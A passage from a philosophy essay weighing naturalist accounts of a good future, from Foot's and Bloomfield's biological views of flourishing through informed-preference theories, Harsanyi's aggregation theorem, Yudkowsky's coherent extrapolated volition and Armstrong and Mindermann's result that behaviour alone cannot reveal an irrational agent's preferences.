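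Thompson calls statements such as "oak trees have deep, sturdy roots" and "humans have 32 teeth" Aristotelian categoricals. They describe what is characteristic of a form of life, and they can be true even if most members of the species lack the feature. Most humans, for example, have fewer than 32 teeth. Together with a fact about an individual, these statements support an evaluation. If lionesses teach their cubs to hunt, and this lioness does not, then she is defective in that respect.

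To decide which features matter most, Foot looks at what members of a species need to develop, maintain themselves and reproduce. An oak needs its roots to stay upright and draw up water, so an oak with shallow roots is defective even if it never faces a storm. Levy (2009) adds that a slow deer is defective even on a day when a faster one runs into a trap. A defect also need not harm the individual. Something is wrong with a wolf that eats what the pack kills but never joins the hunt, and with a honeybee that doesn't dance to direct the others, even if neither suffers for it.

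Foot thinks that we evaluate people in the same way. Everyone accepts as a plain fact that an owl that can't see in the dark has bad eyesight. She sees no reason why facts about human life can't likewise settle whether a person's will is good. Humans live by cooperating, so a person who never keeps her word has something wrong with her, much as the free-riding wolf does. According to Micah Lott's *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, she treats moral goodness as a special case of the natural goodness that all living things can have. Bloomfield (2022) notes in *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology* that she even holds that "good" means the same in "good roots" as in "good will".

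Rosalind Hursthouse, who acknowledges a debt to Foot, distinguishes four ends that living things can have. Plants have two, to survive and to continue their species. More sophisticated animals have a third, the enjoyments and freedom from pain characteristic of their kind, and social animals have a fourth, the good functioning of their group. We evaluate an animal's parts, reactions, actions and emotions by how well they serve these ends. Humans have all four ends but pursue them by reasoning, so they can ask whether some other way of living would be better. On this view, courage and honesty are virtues because people who have them serve the four ends well.

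The four ends can conflict. A soldier who dies covering her comrades' retreat serves her group but not her own survival. Hursthouse's list doesn't include a rate for trading one end against another, so it can't rank lives the way a utility function ranks lotteries. We can still use it to judge that a life which serves all four ends badly is a poor one.

### Bloomfield's biological version

Foot thought that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be, since a person may have good reason to put her work first. She concluded that human good differs from the good of plants and animals. So she, Thompson and Hursthouse speak of life forms and do not rely on biologists to say how humans flourish. Philip Kitcher complained that Foot did not take the details of current biology seriously enough.

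Paul Bloomfield tries to do better by basing eudaimonia on biological function. He says that a heart is not doing what hearts ought to do during a heart attack, and that parents who neglect their children are not behaving as parents ought to. He thinks the difference between working properly and malfunctioning provides the only kind of "ought" that ethics needs. In *Tracking Eudaimonia* (2018), he gives the example of bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north, away from surface water with enough oxygen to poison them. He argues that our reasons to become virtuous are of the same basic kind as a bacterium's reasons to swim where its magnets pull.

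Biologists usually assign functions to parts of an animal, such as the heart. But an animal also does some things as a whole, including eating, sleeping, finding its way, mating and raising young. Each species has evolved its own ways of meeting these challenges, which Bloomfield calls life problems. He defines eudaimonia in terms of them:

*A member of a species flourishes if and only if it has developed, to a high or excellent degree, its propensities for carrying out the whole-animal functions characteristic of the species, which solve the species' characteristic life problems in normal environments.*

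Bloomfield suggests that for humans these propensities are the virtues. Courage controls the instinct to fight, flee or freeze, temperance manages appetites and emotions, justice governs our dealings with other people, and wisdom guides the rest. Evolution gave us the capacity to develop these traits, as it gave us the capacity for language, but each person still has to learn courage as she has to learn English. He offers his definition as a synthetic identity and compares it to the discovery that a proper diet is a certain combination of vitamins, proteins and calories.

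Bloomfield also thinks Foot was wrong to treat childlessness as a reason to separate human good from biology. The leading theory defines an organism's fitness as its propensity to survive and reproduce, which can differ from what actually happens to it. If lightning strikes one of two identical twins, they were still equally fit beforehand. In parts of Mexico, families have expected the youngest daughter to stay single and look after her parents, and there is no reason to think these women were less fit than their married sisters. A sterile animal does have a fitness of zero, but Bloomfield says even a mule can flourish, because it can be excellent at solving a mule's life problems.

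One problem with basing eudaimonia on fitness is that nobody can measure an individual's fitness. We would have to observe many copies of the same organism in different conditions. Bloomfield accepts that, for the same reason, we can't measure a person's eudaimonia in practice. He replies that a quantity can be real even if we can't measure it, and that evolution could not happen unless some individuals were fitter than others. This is a fair defence of the claim that there are facts about flourishing, but someone choosing between two futures would still need indirect evidence of how much flourishing each contains.

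### Whether evolved functions aim at flourishing

On the standard Darwinian account, the function of an organism's part is what it contributes to survival and reproduction. William FitzPatrick objects that an organism's welfare matters in natural selection only as a means of copying its genes. The male redback spider often throws itself onto the female's fangs while mating, and the males she eats tend to fertilise more of her eggs. If natural selection sets the standard, this spider is functioning well. FitzPatrick argues that if we appeal to biological ends, we can't treat welfare as the final end just because we prefer it.

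Foot can reply that she uses "function" in a different sense, to mean the part a feature plays in the life of a species, which a naturalist could describe without knowing anything about genes. But David Copp and David Sobel point out that biologists can evaluate the same animal in several ways. One might ask how well its traits spread its genes, and another how well it does in a particular habitat. Foot and Hursthouse need to explain why their way of evaluating animals has more authority than these.

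Bloomfield stays with evolutionary biology and replies that flourishing depends on propensities, not on whether genes actually get copied. On this view childless people can flourish, but FitzPatrick could restate his objection in terms of propensities. Suppose a raider has an even chance of dying before he has any children, but will otherwise father six who survive. A settled farmer has a 95% chance of raising two children and will otherwise have none. On average, men like the raider leave 0.5 × 6 = 3 surviving children, and men like the farmer leave 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. If we measure fitness by the expected number of offspring, as biologists often do, the raider is fitter.

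Bloomfield bases eudaimonia on only some of an organism's propensities, including the propensity to be a good parent. The raider is a bad parent, so Bloomfield doesn't have to say that the raider flourishes more. He adds that a species would die out if the traits that made its members flourish differed too much from those that made them good parents. That is plausible, but a species can easily survive with some raiders in it, so this doesn't show that a raider's life goes badly.

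Much therefore depends on what Bloomfield means by a "high or excellent degree". If being excellent means being better at solving life problems than most other people, the definition is descriptive, but it has the strange implication that a future in which everyone became twice as capable would contain no more flourishing than before, because nobody would have moved ahead of anyone else. If we instead measure excellence by how much a trait helps a person survive and reproduce, the raider again does well. Bloomfield could say that excellence means solving life problems justly and wisely, which is close to what he says about humans. But then a descriptive account of flourishing requires a descriptive account of justice and wisdom.

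### The bad side of human nature

Humans also have characteristic ways of living that few people would include in an ideal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics cite destroying the environment, fighting wars over ideology and caring mostly about a small circle of family and friends. "Humans fight wars" seems as true of our species as "wolves hunt in packs" is of theirs. Elijah Millgram draws on anthropology and evolutionary psychology to argue that natural selection has left us with tendencies to infanticide, rape and domination in certain circumstances. He calls it pollyannish to suppose that justice is part of the human form of life.

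Bloomfield accepts that we have such tendencies but replies that many of them have stopped being useful. A taste for sugar and salt helped people survive when both were scarce, but it now makes people ill. Likewise, mothers in desperate conditions have sometimes killed newborns they couldn't care for, but mothers who have non-violent options don't do this unless they have a serious disorder. Anger helps to scare off an attacker, but a man who shouts at his children after a bad day at work is in no danger, and Bloomfield counts his anger as a malfunction.

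Bloomfield gives a similar explanation of racism. Our ancestors needed to tell allies from enemies quickly, and people who looked different were more often enemies. He argues that race was only a rough sign of this, and cites experiments in which Katherine Kinzler and her colleagues asked five-year-olds to choose friends. The five-year-olds preferred children of their own race when the other children were silent, but when they heard the children speak, they preferred a child of another race with a native accent to a child of their own race with a foreign one. The results support his claim that the mechanism does not track race as such. But choosing friends by accent is also a prejudice, and the experiments suggest that people still divide others into "us" and "them" much as they always did.

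This reply also conflicts somewhat with the definition of eudaimonia. Bloomfield says that a species' normal environments are those in which it evolved, and hostility to strangers may have solved life problems very well there. To call it a malfunction, we have to judge it by the environment we live in now. Yet he also says that what makes creatures like us flourish doesn't change with our environment. He can answer that hostility only ever helped people survive, and that flourishing takes more than survival. This may be right, but it again relies on the word "excellent".

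Copp and Sobel raise the related objection that, in a society that practises slavery, a person who goes along with it might have a long life full of love and achievement, and lose all of this if she speaks out. Bloomfield answers with the example of Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal while owning slaves. Bloomfield argues that Jefferson's hypocrisy harmed him, and that he would have had a better life if he had freed his slaves, sold his estate and lived more modestly. Many people would agree, but probably because they value integrity more than comfort. It is hard to see how a biologist could discover that Jefferson was worse off.

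### Replies that appeal to practical reason

Neo-Aristotelians usually answer the objection from bad human traits by appealing to reason. Foot says that animals go for good things they see, whereas "human beings go for what they see as good". The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot* explains that she regards vices as defects in how a person responds to reasons. On this view, the human way of living is how a practically wise person would live. Such a person would not fight an ideological war, so the frequency of these wars doesn't make them part of human flourishing. Lott and John Hacker-Wright have defended such replies.

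The reply also helps with a question Gary Watson asked in 1990. Even if we know what is characteristic of our species, why should we care about living that way, and not "like pigs or gangsters"? On Foot's view, a gangster's life is defective because he fails to respond to reasons he has. If she is right, he can't dismiss the criticism by saying he doesn't care about his species.

The account now seems circular. A good human lives in the characteristic human way, which is to live as practical reason directs. To find out what practical reason directs, we look at how a person with practical wisdom reasons. But a person with practical wisdom is one who reasons as a good human does, and a good human is what we set out to define.

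Some neo-Aristotelians try to avoid the circularity by defining a good person in terms of the purpose of a human life. But if biology determines that purpose, the objections about reproduction return, and if ethics determines it, the definition is circular again. Others reply that being a good person still consists in being a certain kind of organism with a certain kind of mind, which is a natural fact even if we can't use scientific methods to find out which kind is good. John McDowell holds that human nature, in the sense that matters for virtue, is not a subject for scientific investigation. Lott goes further and suggests that neo-Aristotelians should stop claiming to be naturalists.

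The circle prevents Foot's theory from defining eudaimonia in descriptive terms, but it isn't necessarily a fault in her ethics. Perhaps nobody can understand flourishing, virtue and good reasoning separately, and a theory can still teach us something by connecting them. The appeal to reason may make human nature less important than Aristotle thought. If reasoning well is what matters, the same standard could apply to any rational creature, which is closer to Kant's view than to Aristotle's.

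Bloomfield avoids the circle by treating which lives flourish as an empirical question. In response to Watson's question about gangsters, he says he would bet that the saint flourishes more. But he accepts that if research showed a gangster's life to be the best available to humans, Al Capone should replace Socrates as a moral exemplar. This makes his theory more testable than Foot's. It also weakens the authority of the ideal, because many people would conclude from such a finding that flourishing, as Bloomfield defines it, was not what they wanted from a good life.

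### Whether a future can be good

Aristotelians often combine their view of flourishing with a claim about the word "good" that Peter Geach made in 1956. Geach distinguished two kinds of adjective. A brown mouse is also a brown animal, but a large mouse is not necessarily a large animal. "Large" is an attributive adjective, which means that its standard depends on the noun it modifies. "Good" seems to work the same way, since a good tennis player who is also a father is not necessarily a good father.

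Judith Jarvis Thomson developed this into a theory. She calls some kinds, such as knives, "goodness-fixing" because if we know what a knife is, we know what a good one would be like. Smudges are not a goodness-fixing kind, so nothing is simply a good smudge. A smudge can still be good in some respect, such as for use in a Rorschach test, in which psychologists ask people what they see in inkblots. Things can also be good for someone.

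This theory is a serious challenge to anyone who wants an ideal of the future. The future that people hope to bring about is a state of affairs, and Thomson argues that states of affairs are not a goodness-fixing kind. If so, "this is a good future" has no more content than "this is a good smudge" until someone says in what respect, or for whom, the future is good. Moore's method of judging imagined universes would then be a mistake, and so would any attempt to maximise the goodness of the whole.

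Nicholas Sturgeon replies that the idea of a good state of affairs seems to make sense. If it does, "good" may sometimes work like "brown" and refer to the same property whatever noun it modifies. The example of Frank's tennis shows only that "good" doesn't always work this way.

Thomson's supporters can explain many of the judgements that seem to support Sturgeon. We all understand the claim that a future with malaria is worse than the same future without it, but we could take this to mean that it is worse for the people who catch malaria. Choices that affect which people will exist are harder for them to explain. Suppose that one policy leads to a future of short and painful lives, and another leads to a future of long and happy lives for entirely different people. If the short lives are worth living, the first future may not be worse for anyone in it, since those people would not otherwise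 have existed. Most people still think that the first future is worse.

This seems to favour Sturgeon, although an Aristotelian could say that the second future contains better human lives and that a benevolent person would prefer it. The Aristotelian would then be judging the lives and the chooser, without applying a standard to the future itself. That may be enough when one set of lives is clearly better, but it gives much less guidance when one future has more people and the other has better lives, because flourishing is a standard for a single organism or, in Hursthouse's theory, for an organism and its group.

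### Futures in which people change human nature

If flourishing depends on human nature, creatures with a different nature would flourish in different ways. Bloomfield accepts this and says that if we had exoskeletons like lobsters, danger and courage would be different, and if we lived by photosynthesis, temperance would be too. If adults lived alone, as male orangutans do, we would owe each other different things. He quotes Darwin, who thought that if people were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

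Bloomfield distinguishes changes in human nature from changes in what people believe or do. If Hitler had won the war and later generations had admired him, they would have been wrong, because human nature would have stayed the same. So moral truth depends on our nature but not on our opinions. He makes this point about other paths evolution could have taken, but it has awkward consequences for a future in which people can choose their nature.

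The view can guide some of those choices. Curing a disease restores a function. A treatment that helped people control their fear would help them solve a problem that humans already have, so it should count as an improvement. The view is harder to apply to changes in the life problems themselves. Suppose people could redesign their children so that they never felt lonely and never needed friends. These children would lack something important by the standard of present human nature, but they might flourish completely by the standard of their own, just as an orangutan can flourish alone.

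Bloomfield compares each organism with the life problems of its own species, so his definition gives no way to decide which of two species it would be better to create. If we only had to make sure that everyone flourished, the easiest way would be to design people whose problems were trivial. It isn't clear that his definition even applies to such people, because it refers to the environments in which a species evolved, and a newly designed species would not have evolved in any.

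Aristotelians could insist that present human nature remains the standard, whatever our descendants are like. But natural selection produced that nature without aiming at anyone's good, and it includes the hostility and cruelty that Millgram describes. If people could remove those traits, knowing which traits are characteristic of humans would not tell them whether they should. Foot's followers have a better answer, since they can say that people should make only the changes they have good reason to make. But then reasons would determine what human nature should become, so facts about human nature would not be the final standard of a good future.

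## The view that a good future is what informed people would want

Other naturalists base a person's good on facts about her rather than about her species. On their view, people who could redesign human nature should ask what they would want if they properly understood the alternatives. Henry Sidgwick suggested such a view in the nineteenth century. Rosati (1995) calls the modern versions "Ideal Advisor" accounts because they link a person's good to the advice she would get from a perfectly informed version of herself.

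### Lonnie's glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so drinking it would make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Lonnie-Plus knows that clear liquids would soon help, even with the homesickness. If he were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want himself to want clear liquids and not milk. On Railton's account, this is how we can tell that clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

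The adviser has to say what he would want in Lonnie's position, not what he wants for himself. For example, someone who already knows everything doesn't need an encyclopedia, but he might well want his ignorant self to read one.

Railton also thinks that a person's good can explain how their wants change. In his story, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, and then buys 7-Up because he recognises the sign in a shop window. He drinks several bottles and wakes up feeling much better. After more trips and illnesses, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels ill in this way, although he may never learn why they work. If wants often adjust to interests like this, people should usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and should agree most about matters in which they are most alike. Railton admits that the process is unreliable and that many people never recognise some of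 their most basic interests. The process is also little help with choices that people can make only once, including many about the long-run future.

### Other versions

Richard Brandt proposed a similar test in 1979. He called a desire rational if it would survive or result from "cognitive psychotherapy", the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The person asks what she herself would want after this process, so the test involves no adviser. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who should ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. If he hesitates only because his parents taught him that serious scholars never leave Harvard, repeated reflection on the facts might remove his reluctance.

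In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith applies the idea to reasons. He holds that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual circumstances. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified. Smith therefore includes more in rationality than Railton, who requires only that the adviser be good at choosing means to ends.

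David Lewis (1989) distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. An addict may desire a drug but wish she didn't. Lewis thinks that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. The main condition is that we imagine the thing as fully as possible, which takes more than knowing a list of true statements about it. His definition resembles one that Moore rejected, but Lewis replies that a definition can be correct without being obvious.

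### Why the result is supposed to be objective

Railton describes moral properties as "objective, though relational", and his account of a person's good has both features. It is relational because what is good for one person, such as clear liquids for Lonnie, might do nothing for a traveller with a different illness. It is also objective, because whether clear liquids are good for Lonnie depends on his body, tastes and situation, not on what he or anyone else believes. A person's past choices can affect what is good for her now, just as they can affect her weight, but she can't change either simply by wanting to.

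This account also does better than the biological ones on the test of authority. Suppose a woman who wants to be a judge learns that she would drop this ambition if she knew what the work was like. She will probably take this as a reason to reconsider. She could more easily dismiss as irrelevant the fact that judging is not characteristic of her species.

A drawback of this account is that anything informed people turn out to want counts as good. *Eudaimonic Utilitarianism*, a forum essay, borrows John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If her informed self would still want this for her, then on this account counting grass is good for her. Railton accepts that some people may need unappealing things in order to flourish. He thinks we can criticise a cruel desire as immoral without claiming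 that satisfying it could never be good for the person who has it. That seems reasonable for one person's good, but it makes informed preference less attractive as an ideal for a whole future.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Lonnie-Plus needs only a few extra facts to give good advice about drinks. Choosing between whole lives takes far more knowledge, and some of it may be impossible to combine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Sobel and Rosati argue that what we know affects what our experiences are like, so a fully informed adviser could not know what it is like to experience things in ignorance. For example, a woman might spend her life in a closed religious community and never hear of any other way to live. An adviser who knows all the alternatives can't find out how her life feels to her while he keeps them in mind.

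Perhaps the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before he starts the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But he would then be comparing memories, and the cold-water experiment showed that memory can badly misrepresent an experience. His verdict might also depend on which life he remembered first.

Full information might also damage the adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone aware of every danger and oddity might become neurotic or suicidally depressed. Or he might think of life with an ordinary mind as we think of life after a severe brain injury, and advise us to end it. Loeb (1995) questions whether the advice of someone so different from us would have anything to do with our good.

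Railton treats this as a problem of measurement. Even asking people about their preferences can change them, so he says we need a "perturbation theory" to correct for the effects of informing people. Physicists have such a theory for thermometers, and can calculate how much a cold one cools the tea it measures. If knowledge depressed an adviser, we would need to know what he would have said if it had not depressed him in order to correct his advice, and no psychologist has a theory that could tell us.

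He also suggests that we could reach full information by small steps. We can often predict how one new fact would change someone's desires, so we might be able to extrapolate through a long series of facts. This assumes that the order of the facts makes no difference, which he calls a big "if". If someone who learns about factory farming before she learns to cook ends up with different desires from someone who learns them in the opposite order, full information doesn't determine a single set of preferences. This problem hardly affects advice about Lonnie's drink, where a little information is enough, but it is much more serious when the choice is between futures that nobody has experienced.

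Rosati also doubts that the adviser has authority over us. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu explains Rosati's worry that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. For example, the adviser of a timid man who admires courage might recommend a quiet life because it suits his temperament. Beaulieu replies that the man's ideal is one of his motives, so the adviser should take it into account. This is a good reply, but the adviser still has to decide how much weight to give the ideal against the timidity.

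### Whether reasoning well is a descriptive matter

An idealised preference is a descriptive fact only if we can describe the idealisation without using evaluative words. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist John Harsanyi tried to define a person's "true" preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with "the greatest possible care" and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice" (quoted in *Eudaimonic Utilitarianism*). It is hard to say which facts are relevant, or which state of mind is most conducive to rational choice, without some idea of which choices are good. For example, a patient may refuse surgery she needs if she pictures it in vivid detail, or agree to surgery she doesn't need if she doesn't picture it at all. Harsanyi also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment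 or malice, which is plainly a moral judgement, though one most people would approve of.

Railton avoids most of this difficulty because he counts a person as rational to the extent that she acts efficiently, given her beliefs and desires. Efficiency is a descriptive notion, but the woman who counts grass may be perfectly efficient. Smith's requirement that desires be coherent and unified might exclude her, but we can ask why unity is an improvement. A woman who loves both her children and dangerous mountains would have more unified desires if she stopped caring about either. An account that includes less in good reasoning is easier to state descriptively, but it may have to endorse stranger preferences.

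*Eudaimonic Utilitarianism* shows how easily a further standard can enter this view unnoticed. It describes eudaimonia as what people would want with perfect information and perfect rationality. It grants that a rational philosopher who decides that life is not worth living has a "true" preference to die, but says that his death would not maximise his eudaimonia. That can only be right if eudaimonia is something other than what he rationally prefers.

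### Whether the advice makes things good

Good advisers usually recommend things because those things are good for us. If being good for us just consisted in being what our advisers would recommend, this explanation would be backwards.

Railton agrees, and holds that Lonnie's interests explain the advice, not the reverse. He compares this to radioactive decay. Suppose a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. A physicist who knew all the relevant facts would be one-fifth confident that this would happen, but her confidence would not make the chance one in five. Similarly, Lonnie's dehydration, his tastes and the effects of various drinks make clear liquids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus only responds to these facts.

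The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this answers the objection but leaves us "somewhat adrift", because we no longer know what makes those facts count as Lonnie's good. His dehydration and his shoe size are both facts about him, and we need to explain why only the first bears on his good. Railton could reply that the advice only identifies which facts we are talking about. In the same way, we can identify temperature as whatever two bodies share when they stop exchanging heat, although that description doesn't make anything hot.

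But physicists found a single quantity that plays this role in every case. Clear liquids, a career in philosophy and the company of old friends may have nothing in common except that informed people would recommend them to themselves. If so, the advice seems to be what makes them good. If they have something else in common, such as making people healthier or happier, that property looks like the real ideal, and the advice is only a way of detecting it. Railton expects informed advice to correlate well with physical and psychological well-being, but he doesn't identify a person's good with either.

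### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if we knew what every informed person would want, we would still have to combine their wants to rank whole futures. Railton proposes that the right action is the one that would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about how such a point of view has to combine them. It applies to a fixed group of n people and to lotteries over whole futures, and it has three conditions:

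- Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so each person has a utility function u₁, u₂, … uₙ.
- The overall ranking, which orders the lotteries as better or worse for the group, satisfies the same axioms, so it has a utility function W.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall ranking places them level.

Given these conditions, W must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

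W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

If we also require the overall ranking to favour any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, every weight must be positive.

The proof starts from the third condition, which implies that W depends only on the individual utilities. Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose between two futures. Each person's expected utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for the two futures, and W for the toss must also be halfway between its values for them. The same holds for any other odds. A function of the individual utilities with this property has to be a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added.

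The theorem excludes, for example, favouring equality by multiplying people's utilities together. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann gets 1 and Ben 0, or Ann 0 and Ben 1. Each has an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and getting 0.5 each for certain. The third condition therefore requires the two options to rank equally. But multiplication scores the toss 0, because both possible results score 0, and scores the certain future 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

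The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the axioms to the overall ranking. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and it would be equally good for either to have it. The independence axiom implies that a coin toss between them is no better than giving the dose to Ann. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. We could reply that the fairness of the toss is part of the outcome, but then the outcomes are no longer just facts about who gets the medicine.

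The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, or whether to use people's actual preferences or their informed ones. Since it assumes a fixed population, it can't be used to compare a future of ten billion people with a future of one billion.

### Why the scale needs a further judgement

Suppose future A gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and future B gives Ann 0 and Ben 0.8. If we add the numbers with equal weights, A is better. But the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so we could also double all of Ben's numbers, and then B is better.

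| | Ann | Ben | Total | Total with Ben's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Future B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

B is now better, although neither Ann nor Ben would choose differently in any situation. B is better whenever we multiply Ben's numbers by more than 1.25. The theorem guarantees that some weights exist for any overall ranking that meets its conditions, but it doesn't determine which ranking we should adopt.

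One popular rule gives each person's worst possible future a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. Suppose Ben's 0.8 for B comes from this rule, because he likes a third future, C, even more. If C becomes impossible, B becomes his best future and scores 1. A and B then tie, although neither future has changed. The rule also gives the same range of scores to someone who cares intensely about how the future goes and to someone who hardly cares.

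We might instead try to measure how strongly Ann and Ben feel, perhaps from their brain activity. Even if we could measure this well, we would still have to decide whether equally strong feelings should count equally, which is a judgement about what matters. Ann might think the depth of a commitment matters more than the strength of the feeling it produces.

Harsanyi suggested imagining living as Ann, with her tastes, and then as Ben, with his. He thought that people's preferences have causes in their biology and life history, so enough knowledge of psychology would let us make the comparison objectively. Railton similarly asks whether satisfying one interest would matter more to me if I were Ann than satisfying another would if I were Ben. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly definite and similar answers. Their agreement would be a descriptive fact that could fix the scale,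 but if they disagreed, we would need to choose whose answer to use. Either way, Railton's requirement to count everyone equally is a moral standard, and he accepts that a rational person may have no reason to obey it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed that an AI system far more capable than people could work out what people would want under better conditions and then act on the result. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. He argued that if programmers instead wrote their own moral opinions into such a system, they might impose their mistakes on everyone who came after them.

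A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more like the person she wishes she were. In Yudkowsky's simplest case, a man who wants a diamond chooses box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated volition is to have box B. Yudkowsky's definition, as quoted in *Eudaimonic Utilitarianism*, also asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky's proposed machine would extrapolate everyone's volition and act only where the results agreed strongly enough. He wanted it to need more agreement to act than to refrain from acting.

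Harsanyi's formula ranks futures even when people want opposite things, whereas Yudkowsky's machine looks for agreement. This is more cautious, but it doesn't avoid the problem of scale. Agreement is rarely complete, so the machine has to weigh a few people's strong wishes against many people's mild ones. Its designers would have to settle this and several other matters:

- They must decide whose volition to extrapolate. Yudkowsky proposed humanity's, which leaves open how to treat infants and people with dementia. It also excludes animals, except so far as people would want to include them. Future people are difficult to include because the machine's actions will affect who they are.
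- They must decide how far to extrapolate. An extra hour of thought might change little, but after a thousand years of growing up together people might want things that no one alive would recognise or accept.
- They must choose the order in which the simulated people learn things, and whom they meet along the way.
- They must decide which wishes about oneself to follow. A fanatic may wish that he were more fanatical.
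- They must set the level of agreement at which the machine acts, and decide what it does when it finds none.

Yudkowsky wanted to let humanity make some of these choices by extrapolating people in the way they would wish. But finding out what people would wish about procedures would itself require an initial procedure. Two initial procedures might each produce people who approve of the procedure that produced them. Once the designers have made all these choices, what the machine would compute may be a descriptive fact, but it would not follow that the designers had made the right choices.

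### Inferring what people want from what they do

A machine would also need to know what people want now before it could work out what they would want with more information. It can't assume that people choose what they want, since Lonnie wants to feel better and chooses milk. Railton noticed a related difficulty in that we work out a person's beliefs and desires partly by assuming that she is fairly rational, so it is doubtful whether these attributions are purely empirical. He thought this difficulty could be overcome but gave no argument that it could.

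Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the difficulty a precise form. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. Her policy π is a complete record of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if together they produce this behaviour:

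p(R) = π

For any reward function at all, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce π. Even if we knew everything Lonnie would ever do, each of these explanations would fit:

| What Lonnie wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| To feel better | Sensibly, but he misjudges what his body needs |
| Each action he performs, for its own sake | He always picks the action he wants most at that moment |
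| Nothing | He goes through the same motions whatever he wants |
| To avoid each action he performs | He always picks the action he wants least |
| To feel worse | He acts as the Lonnie in the first row would if his wants were reversed |

In the second row, the reward function gives 1 to whatever Lonnie does and 0 to everything else. When he orders milk, milk scores 1 and water scores 0, so a planner that picks the highest score picks milk. In the fourth row, milk scores −1 and water scores 0, so a planner that picks the lowest score also picks milk. The reversals of wants and planning in the last row cancel out. Asking Lonnie what he wants would not help by itself, because his answers are also behaviour that each explanation can cover.

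Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior can't distinguish their wants from the exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. For any pair that fits Lonnie, applying the planner to the reward function produces his policy in one simple step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows take only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. The pair in the last row adds only two reversals to the pair in the first, so the two are about equally simple.

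The first row is probably more complex than the three simplest, because it has to specify Lonnie's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of human wants and biases would have to include many facts like this. If we halve an explanation's weight for every extra binary digit in its program, as is standard, an explanation that is only 50 digits longer gets about a million billion times less weight.

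Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but label it a conjecture. Their other results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a planner take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of Lonnie had the shortest program, but they would need to know that explanation first. Assuming we know the whole policy makes the result stronger, because it means that more observation can't solve the problem.

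They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational. Humans must share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational. But the assumptions may not be value judgements. "People usually try to get what they want" might be part of what "want" means, just as "heat flows from hot to cold" is part of what "temperature" means. It would exclude the fourth row without implying that anything is good. However, we would need much more specific assumptions to decide whether a man who works eighty hours a week is ambitious or merely unable to stop, and people with different values may well disagree about him.

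The result is also about behaviour, which is not the only kind of descriptive fact about people. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and bets against Bob, who is acting as if his is even stronger. She may want to win money and expect to because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems confident. If we could see that her reasoning used only the cards, we would know that she wanted the money. Facts about people's brains might therefore settle what they want, which would help Railton's account, since it depends on a person's whole constitution. But we would first have to know which brain states represent cards, money and Bob, which is a new problem of interpretation.

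Later work shows how much depends on the assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an agent whose method of planning we already know. Even then, behaviour in a single environment leaves room for different reward functions. We can assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s and add this to the reward for an action:

Φ(s) − β × (the expected value of Φ in the next situation)

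Here β is the factor by which the agent discounts the next step. The amount we subtract at one step cancels the amount we add at the next, so the agent's expected total changes only by the value of Φ at the start, and its choices stay the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that we can remove this ambiguity, except for a constant, by observing the agent in two environments that work differently enough. But this doesn't help when we don't know how the agent plans.

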